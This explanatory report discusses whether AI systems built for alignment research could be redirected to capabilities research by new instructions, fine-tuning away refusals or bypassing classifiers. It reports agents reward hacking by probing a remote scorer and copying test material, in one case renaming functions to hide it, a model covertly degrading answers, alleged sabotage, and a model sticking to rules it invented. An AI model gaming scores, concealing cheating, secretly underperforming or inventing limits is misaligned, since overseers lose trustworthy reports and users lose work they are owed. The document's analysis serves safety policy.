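# Redirecting an alignment-research AI to capabilities research by prompting or fine-tuning

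## What an alignment-research AI is and what redirecting it means

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things at lower cost. An alignment-research AI is a model that its developer has trained, instructed or restricted to assist with alignment research. Several plans for developing advanced AI safely rely on such models, because few people do this work and AI systems are improving fast. Redirecting such a model means getting it to do capabilities research, by giving it new instructions, getting past the restrictions around it or training it further. If this takes little effort or money, a model built for alignment research may also help people advance AI capabilities.

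### Why people want AI to do alignment research

In a 2022 blog post, *alignment mvp*, Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, suggested that researchers need not solve the whole alignment problem themselves. They could aim for a "minimal viable product", meaning an AI system aligned and able enough to speed up the alignment of more capable systems. His main reason was that the field had more ideas than researchers to pursue them, and automation would let an organisation turn money into progress by buying computing power. He also found it easier to judge an alignment idea than to come up with one, so people could pick the best from a very large number of AI-generated proposals. OpenAI made this company strategy in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), adding that the job needs only "narrower" systems with human-level ability in the relevant fields, which it expected to be easier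 to align than general ones. It conceded that the least capable model able to help might already be dangerous if badly aligned. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever that aimed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", with a four-year deadline and 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date. Joe Carlsmith, who has written at length on the plan, stresses that if AI labour accelerates capabilities while safety work waits on slow and scarce humans, the humans run out of time. By 2026, researchers had built working agents. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, and later Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set versions of Anthropic's model Claude to propose, run and analyse alignment experiments with little human direction.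 Anthropic calls these agents automated alignment researchers (AARs).

Leike also warned in his post that a system "nearby in design space" to the one he wanted could plausibly speed up AI progress more than it speeds up alignment, because most of the time spent on empirical alignment research resembles time spent on machine learning research. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, he said he expected machine learning in general to get very good at designing and running experiments automatically. But he thought an alignment team would have to build its own automation for deciding what to work on, from large questions of direction down to what to do after finishing a paper.

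Cotton-Barratt (2026) draws a similar line in *Three types of automated alignment work*. He writes that the abilities needed for empirical alignment research "very heavily overlap" with those needed for capabilities research. Conceptual alignment research, which asks what to aim for and how to measure it, is harder to automate because it has no verifiable signal of progress. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) likewise describes the problems of alignment research as often "fuzzier" than those of capabilities research. These are judgements from people who know the work, and none of them measured the overlap. They are unlikely to be far wrong about the experimental part, since both kinds of researcher write training code, run it and compare scores.

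Redirection is a practical worry because a model that can run alignment experiments has much of the skill that capabilities research needs. Its assignment, or some limit that its developer has added, keeps it off that research. A model that only predicts the shapes of proteins could not be redirected in this way, because it has no skill at AI research.

### Where a limit can sit

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers make a model. In pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures and other material through the model, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that make up the model. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular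 task.

Post-training then prepares the base model for use. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards outputs it wants and penalises those it does not. Post-training has usually needed far less computation than pretraining. OpenAI reported that fine-tuning InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. Post-training's computation relative to pretraining has probably risen since 2022, because developers now get more of their gains in ability from post-training. Finally, the developer connects the model to other software, such as a chat window, web access, tools and filters, and releases the result as a product.

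A limit to alignment work can enter at any of these stages, and there are four places where it can sit.

The easiest to set up is the instructions, text in which the developer tells the model, each time it runs, what its task is and what to leave alone. Instructions don't change the model's weights, and whoever controls the instructions can replace them.

A limit can also be trained into the model. Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline certain requests, and a developer could in principle use it to make a model decline capabilities research, as models now decline to help with weapons. The model may still have the skills to do that research. Developers often keep a version without the refusal training, called a helpful-only model, for their own tests.

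A developer can also filter requests and answers with a classifier, a separate model that flags those in a restricted category so that the surrounding software can block them. This protects only the product the classifier belongs to, because someone who runs the main model's weights on another machine has no reason to run the classifier too.

Finally, the model may lack the knowledge or skill. A developer can leave material out of the training data so that the model never learns it (data filtering), or train a finished model to lose something it has learned (unlearning). A newer variant, published in July 2026 on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, isolates knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses during pretraining, in separate modules that the developer can switch on or off. Of the four, only missing skill leaves the weights themselves unable to do the forbidden work. It is also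 the awkward one to use for an alignment-research AI, because the skill to leave out is so close to the skill the developer wants.

Developers can combine these limits, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends layering safeguards in general. How much protection the combined limits give depends on who is trying to bypass them.

### Who might redirect a model

The developer has the weights, the training data, the code, the chips and usually a helpful-only version of the model. It can remove the model's technical limits, since it put them there, but its own policy and the law may still restrain it.

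A thief would have the model's weights but not necessarily the developer's training data, research code or staff who know the model, and might have to retrain it without them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers. It also notes that thieves would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push companies to deploy models safely.

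Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its users can lawfully hold the same thing a thief would, a copy of the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do while it still hosts a model: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke access, and shut the model down. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses all of these powers over that copy. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also counts the inability to withdraw or monitor a model among the distinctive properties of open weights. Unlike a victim of theft, the developer chooses when to release the weights, so it can decide beforehand what they should be unable to do.

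Ordinary customers of a served model, which users reach only through the developer's app or programming interface, have much less access. They can send prompts and sometimes training examples, because some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the risk of someone removing a model's safeguards through fine-tuning therefore extends to any model with such a service, and so to most commercial models. Fine-tuning through a service can remove safeguards, but it runs on the developer's machines, where the developer can inspect the examples, test the result and close the account.

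Each kind of access meets the four limits differently:

| Actor | Instructions | Trained refusals | Filters | Missing skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Rewrites them | Uses the helpful-only version, or retrains | Switches them off | Trains the skill in, or uses a model that never lost it |
| Thief, or user of an open-weight model | Writes new ones | Fine-tunes them away | Runs the model without them | Has to train the skill in |
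| Customer of a served model | Can add to them, not delete them | Has to find prompts that work, or fine-tune where the developer allows it | Has to get past them | Can put material in the prompt, or fine-tune where the developer allows it |

### What redirection costs, and what to compare it with

Redirection cost is what an actor must spend on access and modification before the model does capabilities research well:

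redirection cost = access cost + modification cost

A redirected model has to do capabilities research well. If removing its refusals also damages its reasoning, it will accept the work but do it badly, so the cost of redirection includes repairing that damage. It doesn't include the cost of running the research afterwards, because an actor would have to pay for chips whichever model designed the experiments.

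The difficulty of getting access to the model varies far more between actors than the table might suggest. The developer already has access. A user of an open-weight model only has to download it, and a customer pays for a subscription or for each request. A thief has to break into the company that holds the model, and if the model is well guarded, this could easily be the hardest step. How hard the model is to modify depends mostly on where the limit sits. New instructions take minutes to write. Fine-tuning takes examples, some computation and a person who knows how to do it. Restoring a missing skill could take anything from a little training to a great deal, depending on how completely the skill is missing.

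The dollar cost of redirection means little unless it is compared with something, such as the cost of training an equally able research model. An actor who can train one for less has no reason to redirect an existing one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading model from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so almost any redirection looks cheap by comparison. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of redirection, because few actors would start from scratch. They could take an existing open-weight model and train it on the outputs of a stronger one, a method known as distillation, which the same report says has worked with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation requires a stronger model to copy and does not by itself produce a model better than the best existing ones. Where a suitable stronger model is available, though, the fair comparison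 is with the cheapest way to reach equal ability.

The other comparison is with the best general model that the actor can already use. Most actors have capable models available. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), a study of misuse in general, assumes that a bad actor will have access to both weaker open-weight models with no guardrails and stronger served models with safety training. It estimated that open-weight models had lagged proprietary ones by six months or more in the past, and that the gap was closing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the lead of closed models at less than a year. Redirecting an alignment-research AI therefore helps the actor only to the extent that the redirected model is better at capabilities research than the best of these general models. Being better at judging alignment proposals might help little with that work.

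Redirecting an alignment-research AI is worthwhile for an actor only if it costs less than the cheapest equally able alternative, and less than the gain in ability is worth to them. If the general model is just as good at capabilities research, there is no gain, and the actor will use the general model however little redirection costs. A low redirection cost is therefore weak evidence of danger on its own. It becomes serious when the alignment-research AI is well ahead of everything else the actor can use.

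Leike answered his own warning with what was in effect a claim about V. He expected machine learning research to be automated anyway, limited mainly by how capable models are, in which case building an alignment-research AI would not change the overall rate of AI progress. Policy discussions of open-weight models use a similar idea called marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that small additions can add up to a large one, and this applies here too. Even if each new alignment-research AI is only slightly better at capabilities research than the general models of its day, together they can still raise the level that everybody starts from.

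V could be large for commercial reasons, if a developer gave its best research training to the alignment-research AI and sold only weaker models to the public. It could also be large because of a safety policy. Suppose governments or companies agreed to cap the ability of general models but let alignment-research AIs exceed the cap, so that safety work could catch up. The agreement would create a gap in ability between the two, and the longer the agreement lasted, the more a redirected model would be worth to anyone who could get one.

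## Changing the goal of an automated alignment researcher

Both of Anthropic's published studies of automated alignment researchers (AARs) used general Claude models, not models trained only for alignment work. The researchers gave the agents an alignment problem, some tools and a way to check their results. If anything limited the agents to alignment work, it was their instructions. Turning such an agent to capabilities research means giving it a different problem and a different way to check its results. Whether anything else would have to change depends on what the agents do in the course of their research.

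### Nine agents and a single score

Wen and colleagues worked on weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are better than they are at the task, and nobody can run that experiment today. Alignment researchers instead have a small, weak model teach a larger, stronger one. The weak teacher labels the training examples and gets some wrong, and the researcher has to find a way to train the strong student on these labels so that it does nearly as well as it would with correct ones. Wen and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, an open-weight model with about half a billion weights, as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base, with about four billion, as the student. A fine-tuning run took less than two hours, so the agents could try many ideas.

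Every question had two possible answers. The student had to judge which of two chat replies people preferred, or whether a solution to a maths problem was right, or whether a program was right. The agents searched for methods on the chat data, and the researchers kept maths and coding back to see whether the methods would work elsewhere. They scored each method by its "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

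PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best possible accuracy is what the same student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose, for illustration, that the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right and the student would get 80% right after training on correct labels, a gap of 20 points. A student that reaches 64.6% has recovered 4.6 of those points, for a PGR of 0.23, and one that reaches 79.4% has recovered 19.4, for a PGR of 0.97. Two of the authors reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the agents reached 0.97 in five days.

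The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each worked in its own sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the others, with code for training and running models and the humans' methods as a starting point. The agents posted findings on a shared forum and saved their code where the others could copy it. The researchers had removed the correct labels from the sandboxes, so to learn how well a method worked, an agent had to send its predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR. Each agent also got a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Without these directions, the agents converged on a few ideas and, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, scored a little under three times the human result. The main search took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model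 use, or $22 per agent-hour.

Beyond that, Wen and colleagues did not tell the agents how to do research. In earlier trials they had prescribed a workflow, from idea to plan to code to full experiment, and the agents did worse than with no workflow because it led them to start long training runs before they had tested the assumption behind an idea in a small experiment.

The agents found methods that would be familiar to anyone who trains models. One kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best fitted the way the student already represented the data, and scored 0.75. Another trained the student first on the labels that the teacher was most confident about and then on all of them, and scored 0.68. Both are ways of learning from unreliable labels, an old problem throughout machine learning, and neither requires the data to be about alignment.

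The agents also engaged in reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the intended task. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, and used that instead of the teacher. On the coding questions, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some agents worked out the correct label by changing a single prediction, resubmitting the whole set and checking whether the score rose. The authors had predicted none of these tricks, and patching the environment only led to new ones. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the hacked entries.

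It is less clear how well the honest methods carry over to other settings. The best one scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. Another scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on coding. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method had scored 0.78 in the small experiment, but on Sonnet 4 it gained only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect that their way of eliciting the model's preferences was too crude, and they tried only one. Alone, the study shows that the agents can search very well on a small problem with a clear score. It is weak evidence about whether their discoveries help a frontier model, and it would be just as weak if the agents had been looking for capabilities methods.

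### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a task closer to the everyday work of making a model safe. For each of ten known model faults, the agents had to find a way to train a small open-weight model to show the fault less. The faults included deception, hallucination, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), complying with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusals) and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

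In each run, four agents first survey the research literature. Five automated alignment researchers (AARs), all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each AAR reads the survey and a leaderboard of everything tried so far, searches the web, ranks a few possible methods, and writes up its choice as a short paper before it has any results. A separate copy of Claude reads the code and approves or rejects it. The AAR then trains the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and submits it to an evaluator, which returns the scores. The AAR posts these to the forum and starts again.

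The score on each benchmark has nearly the same form as PGR:

closed fraction = (trained model's score − original model's score) / (perfect score − original model's score)

The agents try to close the gap between a model's benchmark scores and 100%. Raising a score from 40% to 70%, for example, closes half of the gap. A method's score is the geometric mean of the fraction closed on each of three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any one of them fails to improve. The evaluator also runs three tests of general ability: MMLU for college-level knowledge, GSM8K for school maths and IFEval for following instructions. It disqualifies any method that clearly lowers the model's score on any of these tests.

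For all ten faults, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never worked with, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods. On the seven faults these people covered, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the people could not see a result and revise, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. More relevant to redirection, the agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea than when they chose their own. If that holds for other problems, someone redirecting such an agent may not need expertise in the new subject.

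Chen and colleagues then tested a setup closer to production. They set Claude Sonnet 5 to work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. The early version had received some initial training on alignment data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not change the training method. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. With the best one, which used around 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets, the model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8 scores 72%. Published recipes for open-weight models use about 300,000 to more than a million examples for the same stage.

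These figures need some care because they come from the same audit that Sonnet 5 was optimising against, and that audit covers only ten faults. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvement would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. Even so, the result partly resolves the doubt left by the Sonnet 4 trial, because an agent's choice of training data changed a frontier model's behaviour by a worthwhile amount with very few examples.

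### Claude on capabilities tasks

Anthropic also tests its models on work that is clearly capabilities research. *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a task that the company repeats for every new release. The model gets code that trains a small AI model, and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

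Speeding up training makes it cheaper, so this is capabilities research by any definition. The 52-fold speedup is Anthropic's own figure for one small task. It doesn't mean Anthropic could train its large models 52 times faster, because its engineers have presumably already found most of the easy speedups there.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is an independent benchmark that measures how well agents can do post-training, and it gives a better comparison with the alignment studies. Each agent gets a small base model, a target benchmark, one chip, internet access and ten hours, but no starter code or training data. The 28 tasks pair each of four base models with each of seven benchmarks, which cover maths, science, coding, using software tools, writing and health advice. Agents may not train on the test questions, alter the scoring or submit a different model, and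 a separate AI model checks for violations.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest weighted average, 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5% before post-training, and the versions their developers had post-trained scored 51.1%. The agents' lead over the base models is less impressive given that a few worked examples in the prompt raised a base model's score to 18.1%. Rank and colleagues expect reaching about 30% to be fairly easy, since much of the improvement comes from teaching the model to answer in the right format. The agents could already beat professionals on narrow targets. One trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of using software tools, compared with 67% for Google's own post-trained version, although the agent had optimised for that one test and Google had been making a general assistant.

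Progress has been quick. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Opus 4.6 scored 23.2% about six months later. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists an official score of 33.84% for Claude Opus 4.8 on a later version of the benchmark that was hardened against cheating. The AARs ran on the same two Opus models, with Opus 4.6 doing the weak-to-strong research and Opus 4.8 doing most of the work on the ten faults.

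Opus 4.6 trained the same model, Qwen3-4B-Base, in both studies. The model was the student in the weak-to-strong study, which asked a question about supervising stronger AI, and one of four base models in PostTrainBench, where the goal was higher scores in subjects such as maths and coding. Opus 4.6 cheated in both. In PostTrainBench, Rank and colleagues flagged it for using test material 12 times in 84 runs, more often than any other agent, and in one case it had renamed functions in a way that hid the copying.

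### Which parts of the loop differ

The work of an AAR and the work of a PostTrainBench agent break down into the same five steps:

| Step | Alignment: Chen and colleagues | Capabilities: Rank and colleagues | Does the goal force a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Literature survey, shared leaderboard, web search | Web search | Only in the subject of the reading |
| Propose | A training method, with a short paper describing it | A training method | No |
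| Code | A training program, which a monitor must approve first | Training scripts, which a judge checks for cheating | No |
| Train | A small open-weight model, about 30 minutes per method | A small open-weight model, ten hours in total | No |
| Score | Safety benchmarks, with a minimum for general ability | Benchmarks of ability | Yes |

The time limits, the write-up and the leaderboard are choices about how to organise the work, and a capabilities team could make the same ones. What has to differ is the problem that the agent reads about and the test at the end. Even the tests have a lot in common. Gao and colleagues describe a shorter version of PostTrainBench, which OpenAI introduced, that scores an agent like this:

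score = (trained model's score − base model's score) / (official version's score − base model's score)

The result cannot go below 0 or above 1. PGR and the closed fraction follow the same pattern, since each measures what share of the distance from a starting level to a target level the agent has covered. For the agent, all three are scores to raise. The work on the ten faults already used some of the capabilities tests. Its evaluator ran GSM8K, one of PostTrainBench's seven targets, to check that no method had damaged the model.

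Gao and colleagues provide further evidence, though they were not studying redirection. To train models to be better at post-training, they turned published research into 281 practice tasks with a common interface. Safety tasks made up 14.6% of the collection, the largest share after general question answering. They then fine-tuned an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on recordings of stronger models completing the tasks successfully, and its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.08 to 29.95. They did not measure how much the safety tasks contributed, and keeping only successful sessions may have removed many of them. But they could use the same process for safety and capabilities tasks.

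For this kind of research, the claim that only the goal and the scorer differ is nearly right, but it leaves out a few things.

The rules around an alignment agent can get in the way of capabilities work. Chen and colleagues forbade their agents from copying the behaviour of a stronger model, because they wanted any gain to come from the method. A capabilities team would often want that copying. Gao and colleagues found that large gains on Arena-Hard, PostTrainBench's test of writing, often came from learning from a stronger teacher. However, Chen and colleagues enforced their rule with a monitor built around the agent, and whoever runs the agent can drop the rule.

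A redirected agent also needs to know the new subject. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap, down from 29.4%. They ran each condition only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A new subject would need a new survey, but agents could write it, as they did the original.

An agent redirected to capabilities research could have all the right skills and still fall well short of human experts. On PostTrainBench, Opus 4.6 covered about 36% of the distance from the base models to the official versions, and Opus 4.8 later covered about 60%. Opus 4.6 recovered 97% of the gap in the weak-to-strong study, but that doesn't show it is naturally better at alignment. The weak-to-strong agents had a combined 800 hours and unlimited attempts at a single problem, whereas each PostTrainBench agent worked alone for ten hours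 per task, trying to match models that expert teams had trained with thousands of chip-hours.

None of these studies tested this directly by taking a working AAR, changing only its problem and scorer, and comparing it with an agent set up for capabilities research from the start. The two would probably differ only slightly at post-training small models. An engineer would need hours or days to write the AAR a new briefing and connect an existing benchmark, and would not need to train it further. Research on the largest models, however, requires many chips and long experiments, and it involves problems that never appear in a four-billion-weight model. An AAR that has worked only on small models has not shown that it can do this research, whether its goal is alignment or capabilities.

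### Why the line is blurred

The comparison so far has assumed that alignment research can be told apart from capabilities research, but a good deal of work lies between them. The distinction is often clear. For example, making training code run faster is capabilities research, and testing whether a model lies about what it knows is alignment research.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example of alignment research that also improves capabilities. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the developer uses its predictions as the reward for training the first model further. This makes the model follow its users' intentions more closely, which is an alignment goal, but it also makes the model far more useful, and so more valuable to sell and build on. Rank and colleagues list RLHF among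 "related alignment and capability-enhancement methods" and credit post-training with major gains in safety, tool use and reasoning.

The weak-to-strong study is also relevant to both alignment and capabilities. Its chat task was to predict which of two replies people prefer, which is what the reward model in RLHF does. A reliable way to train a strong model on poor labels would help with supervising very capable AI, but it would also help developers improve performance in any field where correct labels are scarce or expensive. Anthropic published the result as progress in automating alignment research, then cited it in *When AI builds itself* as evidence of how far Claude can carry out AI development.

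The AI researcher Richard Ngo has argued that the words "alignment" and "capabilities" describe AI systems better than they describe research. What a system can do is separate from what it is trying to do, but a piece of research can change both, and its effects depend on who uses it and for what. On this view, classifying projects as either alignment or capabilities is bound to produce odd results. The definitions used here classify research by its aim, which works for describing an assignment but doesn't determine the effects of the research.

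Safety benchmarks can also lead an alignment agent into capabilities research without anyone redirecting it. Ren and colleagues (2024) found in *Safetywashing* that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with models' general capabilities, so developers could present an ordinary gain in ability as a gain in safety. The models in that study are now old, but the problem matters more when an agent is optimising the score. If more capable models do better on a safety benchmark, the agent can succeed at its assigned task by making a model more capable.

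The work on the ten faults shows one way to limit this and where that limit can fail. Chen and colleagues report that their best methods reduced the faults while leaving general ability largely unchanged, so a safety score can improve for reasons other than capability. Their check rejects methods that lower general ability but accepts any that raise it, which is sensible for a developer who wants a model to be both safe and useful. To keep an agent off capabilities research, the check would also need to limit gains in general ability, but no one would want to discard a good safety method because it also made the model better at maths.

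Some of the faults are also commercial problems. A model that invents fewer facts and ignores instructions hidden in web pages is easier to trust with long unsupervised tasks. An agent that fixes these faults is doing alignment research, judged by its aim, but it is also making a better product. A rule against capabilities research therefore has to allow some ordinary post-training work and forbid the rest, which makes the rule hard to enforce with a classifier.

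### Alignment work that is hard to score

Everything so far concerns outcome-gradable tasks, which are research tasks whose success a program can score. Anthropic says it chose weak-to-strong supervision because it is unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat. The main objection to drawing conclusions from the two AAR studies is therefore that they may have compared capabilities research with the part of alignment research that resembles it most.

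Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute give the fullest version of this argument in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. Their main concern is that automated alignment research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy tasks, where they often cannot. They argue that fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment research than in capabilities research, because capabilities researchers can usually measure what they want. They can train a model, test it, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful system would do something harmful in the real world, and they cannot safely deploy it to find out. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments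 on weaker models, and then judge how well the results apply to the powerful system.

Human judgement is systematically wrong on some of these tasks. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of adding up evidence. Suppose an agent writes ten papers, each suggesting that the next model has no hidden aims. Together they make a strong case if they are independent, but they are worth little more than one paper if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption. Agents with the same weights and training are more likely to share an assumption than ten separate human teams, and training them on human approval tends to leave behind the mistakes that people don't notice. Later experiments would expose such an error in most sciences, but in alignment the first clear sign could be a harmful system already in use.

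Existing agents are good at the crisp work that alignment research shares with capabilities research, and least proven at the fuzzy work that sets alignment research apart. Today's AARs are therefore easy to redirect to capabilities research, but it would be harder to turn a strong capabilities agent into a complete alignment researcher. Chen and colleagues similarly worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because capability gives quicker feedback.

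There is some truth in the argument that an agent built for conceptual alignment research would be harder to redirect because it might be of little use for speeding up training code. Knowing in detail how a model might hide its aims does not help make a model better at maths, and a system that had only learned to review alignment arguments would need to learn a lot before it could run experiments.

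But capabilities research has fuzzy parts too. Somebody has to decide which experiments get computing power and whether a better benchmark score reflects a better model. Anthropic says that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals in both engineering and research. To measure a small part of this skill, the company took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the human's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human had gone wrong, the test does not show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers, but it does suggest that the models' judgement about research is improving in general. An agent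 that is good at noticing when an alignment result means less than it appears to would probably be good at noticing this in capabilities results too.

How easily a conceptual researcher could be redirected also depends on how developers train it. Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train an agent for work that people cannot reliably mark. One is to train it on related tasks that people can mark and hope that the skill carries over. Such an agent would first learn crisp research tasks, such as predicting how experiments turn out, and would keep those skills when it moved to conceptual work. The other is to help people judge the work, for instance by breaking a hard question into smaller ones or having two AI systems debate before a human judge. That could in principle reward good conceptual work directly. Even then, a developer would almost certainly start from a general model that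 can already write and run training code, because no one trains a frontier model from scratch for a single job. A conceptual specialist that is hard to redirect would have to lack those skills, and so far the AARs have depended on them.

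## Blocking capabilities requests on a model served to the public

A developer that sells access to a strong research model can screen customers' requests instead of changing the model's skills. Anthropic has done this since June 2026, with safeguards intended to stop customers from using its best public models to build frontier models, the most capable language models of the day. Anthropic's models are general-purpose, but a company that offered an alignment-research AI to the public would probably need similar safeguards.

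### The hidden limit on Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners, and Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with extra safeguards, chiefly for cybersecurity and biology. Another safeguard covered what Anthropic calls "frontier LLM development" (an LLM is a large language model). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document released with the model, gives three examples of this work: building pretraining pipelines, building the infrastructure that spreads training over many machines, and designing the specialised chips called accelerators.

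When a customer asked Fable 5 for something risky in cybersecurity or biology, the system openly passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but Anthropic at first hid the AI-development limit. According to the original wording, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog (Willison, 2026), Fable 5 would still answer, but the safeguards would make its answers less effective without notifying the user. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the methods that Anthropic named: altering the prompt; steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction; and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the main weights alone. Anthropic estimated that these measures would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026).

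The secrecy lasted about two days. After an outcry, Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible, and Willison quotes its apology, "We made the wrong tradeoff". On 11 June it revised the system card to describe a safeguard that openly falls back to an Opus model, as the cybersecurity and biology safeguards already did. A day later, in an update to its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic suspended access to both models. The visible version had hardly started by then. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, attributes the shutdown to an order from the US Commerce Department, after officials reportedly found ways past the models' safeguards. A successor, Fable 5.1, was in general use by 1 September, according to its system card.

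Some articles published after the hidden controls were withdrawn still describe them as if they applied, including EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* (27 November 2026).

### The dispute over the limit

Anthropic's stated reason was concern about "accelerating other AI developers in building powerful AI systems" that would carry risks like those of its own models, perhaps without comparable precautions. It was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and Anthropic argued that technical enforcement would avoid helping the people most willing to break those terms.

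Much of the anger was about the secrecy. Critics told Fortune that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't. If an experiment fails, a researcher needs to know whether the idea was bad or the assistant was holding back. The problem would be worse for an automated alignment researcher, because it would post the poor result to the shared leaderboard and the other agents might drop a good idea.

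The hidden version looks odder in light of Anthropic's own risk assessment. The same system card lists "undermining R&D within other high-resource AI developers" as one way a misaligned model could do serious harm, and for two days Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5 do something similar on a small scale. Secrecy did have one advantage, because a visible refusal gives a determined user some idea of what the classifier catches. But everyone the classifier flagged by mistake got worse answers and had no way of knowing.

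The episode also left customers suspicious. In November 2026 the entrepreneur Pietro Schirano accused Claude models of sabotaging AI research at every stage, and others made similar complaints about their own projects. Playtech's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric* reports that Edwin Arbus, from Anthropic's communications team, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage anyone's work. He called the first two days of Fable 5 a mistake that the company had quickly fixed. He attributed some of the trouble to excessive caution, saying that on long tasks the model can stick to rules it made up itself. Claude's own apologies don't settle whether it sabotaged work because, as Drew Breunig, founder of the company Cmpnd, pointed out, a chatbot may accept blame even when its original decision was justified.

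unwire.hk's *Claude Code 獲告知程式碼用於訓練新模型 會故意搞破壞？* (2026) reports that the researcher Xinya Du tested the suspicion on a later model, Claude Opus 5.5. Claude did the same tasks with no explanation, with a statement that the code would train a new model, and with that statement plus another that no person would check the output. In one task, Claude had to make code for eight model architectures run faster on a graphics chip without changing its results. Its success rate in the first round was 92% with no explanation and 69% with both statements, and its average time rose from 608 to 865 seconds.

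A larger repeat of the experiment found a smaller gap, and the result was too uncertain to show whether success had fallen at all. In that repeat, Claude did worse when it knew only about the training than when it also knew that nobody would check. A saboteur trying to avoid detection would be expected to do the opposite. Claude also found the right fix in all 81 attempts to repair a small training program. Du's results are preliminary, but they give little support to the charge of deliberate sabotage. They do not explain why Claude took longer, though Du suggests it may have spent the time checking its work.

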